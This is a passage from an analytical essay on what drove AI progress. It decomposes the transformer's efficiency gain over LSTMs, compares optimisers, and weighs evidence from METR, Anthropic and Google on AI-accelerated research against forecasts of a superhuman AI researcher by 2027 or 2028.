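They divide the 1,309 into two factors because early developers probably didn't use transformers in the best way. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra computation on larger models. With ten times as much computation, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger but uses only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that the model and the text should each grow about threefold. At 2023 scale, this better balance reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, which leaves a factor of 352 for the change of architecture.

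Factors multiply, so their shares of the total have to be measured in logarithms:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The "other changes" include an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few of a network's subnetworks for each token. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens and many small inventions might explain the gap, or that their curves are slightly inaccurate. The change of architecture would account for 59% of the full 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

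These figures are much less precise than they look. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to tens of thousands of times more computation than the experiments used. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. In all these cases, the architecture and the balance of data and model size together still account for most of the total.

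### Better optimisers

The LSTM and the transformers were all trained with AdamW, so none of the 352-fold gain came from a change of optimiser. If the 1.67-fold gain from AdamW were included in the total, the optimiser would account for about 6% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Newer optimisers have not changed this picture much. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) compared ten optimisers on models with between 100 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had reported that new optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but had often tuned AdamW less carefully. When every optimiser was carefully tuned, the best ones, such as Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with scale.

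An efficiency factor may still understate what an optimiser contributes. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained by stochastic gradient descent with more than 128 examples per batch. Large training runs need big batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so they may be possible only with an optimiser that stays stable at those batch sizes.

The comparison also leaves out the training objective, which is part of the learning algorithm. Every model in the study learned to predict the next token, so the experiments couldn't reveal any gain from a different objective. In the experiments on multiplication and on networks that recombine what they have learned, a new objective or new training tasks mattered far more than the optimiser did. The history of pretraining therefore shows only that the optimiser contributed little, not that learning as a whole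 did.

### Did the representation win?

The 352-fold gain does not establish that internal representations were the main limit up to 2023. The researchers changed the architecture, kept the optimiser and the objective, and found a larger effect than from anything else, but a change of architecture can help without adding expressive power. In one respect the transformer has less expressive power than an LSTM, which can follow the five cups through any number of swaps. A transformer can't do this in one pass unless TC0 and NC1 are equal.

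The transformer's clearest gain in expressive power is in recall, which an LSTM's fixed-size state limits. Yet even this may not explain the result, because the texts in these experiments were only 128 tokens long. With about 50,000 possible tokens, each token takes up about 16 bits, so a whole text takes up about 2,000 bits. The largest LSTM's hidden state had 384 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold about 6,100 bits. In principle, that was enough for the entire text, but the LSTM would still have had to learn to store the text in its state and retrieve the right part.

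Transformers are also easier to train on connections between distant tokens. In a recurrent network, the error signal travels back through every step between two tokens. If each step passed on 90% of it, only 0.003% would remain after 100 steps. An LSTM's gates reduce this weakening, while attention connects the two tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues also followed the usual practice of cutting off the LSTM's error signal after 32 tokens, so it wasn't trained directly on longer connections. They acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

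The researchers measured the 352-fold gain by counting operations, and processing tokens in parallel saves time without reducing the number of operations. Parallel training therefore can't explain any of the gain, although it is often given as the main reason for the transformer's success. It did let developers carry out training runs large enough for the transformer's advantage to become enormous.

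The change of architecture could therefore have produced a large part of the measured gain by improving learnability. That would fit Olmo Hybrid, which learned from less text after its designers put recurrent layers back, although the ability to track swaps didn't seem to be the reason. Measuring how much of the gain came from expressive power would require training LSTMs with longer error signals and thorough tuning at every size, then seeing how much of the gap remained.

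### Progress after pretraining

The decomposition stops at 2023 and covers only pretraining. Since then, reinforcement learning has become a major source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to models that reason in a chain of thought helped as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. On a logarithmic scale, this gain is larger than the gain from balancing data and model size, but less than half the gain from the transformer.

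Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that they are a poor basis for limiting AI development, partly because they don't reflect reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports some of the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

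| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher on the index. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

This looks like a gain from learning, since the pretrained networks seem to have been about equally good. But o1 and o3 also write long chains of thought before they answer, so reinforcement learning trained them to use expressive power that the architecture already had. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, likewise finds a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as fast afterwards. It cautions that several things changed within the same few months, including how much computation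 the models used per question.

Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes reinforcement learning, though the company's largest models may have exceeded it.

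"Algorithmic progress" in this sense can mean an improvement to any part of the learner. Gundlach and colleagues define a training algorithm as everything except computation, so the transformer itself counts as an algorithmic advance. Kaplan's statement is good evidence that Anthropic relied more on better methods than on bigger training runs, but not that learning algorithms mattered more than representations.

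### How fast methods improve

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency differ widely. The reconstruction of 2012 to 2023 implies a factor of about 2.1 a year, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 study suggests nearly 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead of losses and estimates about 6. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a much higher figure. One commenter objected that a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive that result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation, so later models could match them with much less.

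Even with perfect data, the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used for comparison. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, without inventing anything new, but use 4.1 times as much computation each time, matching the growth rate for notable models. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with roughly the 0.33 power of computation, so it rises by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, each year. Gundlach and colleagues put this apparent progress at 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage and therefore show no progress.

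A forecaster who extends the first trend partly counts the growth of computation twice, once directly and once as algorithmic progress. If the decomposition is right, that part of the progress would also end as soon as training runs stopped growing. Judging by Anthropic's recent models, progress since then seems to have depended less on the size of training runs. However, developing new methods also takes computation, because researchers must run experiments to find and test them (Barnett 2025). Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

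### What each diagnosis predicts

If representation or learning is the bottleneck, it should affect the path of future progress:

| Diagnosis | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The existing parts are enough | Steady gains from more computation, better data and refinement | A long stall despite rising investment |
| A learning algorithm is missing | Gains on tests but not in long-term learning, then a jump | Models with frozen weights that master new fields from notes |
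| Expressive power is the limit | A plateau until someone finds a new architecture | Continued gains with the same architecture |

A sudden jump in capability wouldn't by itself show whether representations or learning algorithms had been the limit. The transformer produced a jump through a change of architecture, and reasoning models produced one mostly through a change of training. A smooth trend wouldn't settle the question either, because in the quantization model many sudden gains in separate skills add up to a smooth curve. A plateau could also come from a shortage of data or chips.

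The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against a plateau at or below the present level. Solving the hundreds of open problems that Aaronson described and proving the Unique Games Conjecture took long chains of original reasoning. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its architectures, so the results don't show that an ordinary transformer was enough. They also don't show whether a system can build up expertise over years, which Sutton and Byrnes think requires a new learning algorithm. A system that can't do this could still solve problems that take a few hours of computation, but it could be much worse at the work of a whole career.

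If LeCun's proposal to predict representations instead of pixels is right, a new training objective should also produce a jump, but first in video and robotics. Progress in mathematics is only weak evidence for or against the proposal.

### The speed-up at Anthropic and Google

The most detailed recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup.

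METR guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index might overstate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. The website Globaia notes that adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that the rivals' earlier models may have been tuned more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also quotes METR as finding no evidence of serious obstacles in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

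A missing learning algorithm has not prevented rapid improvement on these tasks. But outsiders can't tell from the report which part of the learner improved, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster".

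In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computation and investment. Its leaders sounded more optimistic. The blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist (2026) quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI).

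The two companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. Neither report compares architectures with learning algorithms.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The AI Futures Project, a group known for the scenario "AI 2027", revised its forecasts after the METR report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. The term means AI so capable that a leading company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

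They reached the 2027 forecast by several routes:

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

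All of these methods extrapolate a measure of what AI systems accomplish. Even the full model doesn't separate better representations from better learning. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the AI methods. To estimate when AI can automate coding, they prefer to take the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtract one, and extrapolate the result. A speed-up of 1.5 gives 0.5, which doubles to 1 when engineers work 2 times as fast and to 2 when they work 3 times as fast.

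The forecast is sensitive to new evidence. In August 2026, even the version of the model with the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues now infer a speedup of that size from METR's report. They had already shortened their forecasts in the spring, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI programmers were improving faster than expected.

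Others accept much of the evidence but expect a slower pace. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he adds that the publicly released models alone would suggest one sudden improvement with no lasting change in the rate of progress, so the case for acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

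A more basic objection is that a trend in test results is weak evidence about general ability. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus criticised METR's earlier practice of rating a programming task by how long it takes a person and then extending the trend to all intellectual work. The trend has since held up better than he expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, by METR's measure, Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could test. Success on such tasks still might not carry over to research with no clear goal, for example if AI systems lack a learning algorithm that such research requires.

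### Automated research as a way past the bottleneck

If AI systems can do AI research, they might find the missing architecture or learning algorithm themselves. People then wouldn't need to identify the bottleneck first, though it would still affect the speed of progress. DiscoRL has already discovered a better reinforcement learning rule within a framework that people designed.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August 2026 and taken part in over 90%. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish expects AI's growing share of algorithm research to speed up progress even without much larger training runs. But METR found that the speed-up still comes mainly from AI assisting people, with only early signs of AI making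 important contributions entirely by itself.

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive, yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. METR considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence, but the two figures could both be right. For example, if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the total time would fall to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of the original, so the work as a whole would be only 1.8 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and experiments also need computation.

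The need for experiments may be a particular problem when the missing part is an architecture. If the curves for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer are extended below the measured range, they cross at around 3 × 10^12 operations, so a researcher who could only run experiments smaller than that would have preferred the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues warn that other valuable methods might look unhelpful until someone tries them at great expense. Thousands of automated researchers could therefore reject the right idea if they had little computation.

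If the missing piece is an algorithm for continual learning, testing candidates could be slow. A new optimiser can be scored after a short training run, but a system meant to build up expertise over months may need months of testing. Inventing the algorithm may also take the kind of long-term learning that present systems lack, in which case people would have to do that part of the work. Present systems might still find it, just as DreamCoder found useful new functions by searching through combinations of simpler ones.

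### Which forecasts depend on the answer

A forecast that AI will keep improving at well-specified tasks over the next year hardly depends on whether representations or learning algorithms are the bottleneck. Both have improved in the past, and the forecast only requires their combined progress to continue. The effect of deliberate delays doesn't depend much on the bottleneck either. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security. If such delays grow, they will weaken a central assumption of the 2027 forecast.

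The prediction that AI will fully replace human researchers in 2027 depends more on the question. It can come true only if people don't need long-term learning to do the best research, notes and long contexts can substitute for it, or someone finds a suitable algorithm in time. If Byrnes is right about frozen weights, AI could keep improving on METR's index while people still do the part of research that requires building new concepts over years. Sutton and Javed hope to solve continual learning within the next couple of years, so even their diagnosis doesn't imply a long delay.

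The question matters most for forecasts that reach further ahead or assume a limit on computation. Gundlach and colleagues think future gains may again depend on rare new architectures and larger training runs. If so, a cap on computation would slow algorithmic progress too. If the main gains now come from better training objectives and reinforcement learning, a cap on the size of training runs might slow it much less. With that possibility in mind, McCandlish supports lowering the regulatory threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, since some of Anthropic's frontier models would fall below 10^26.
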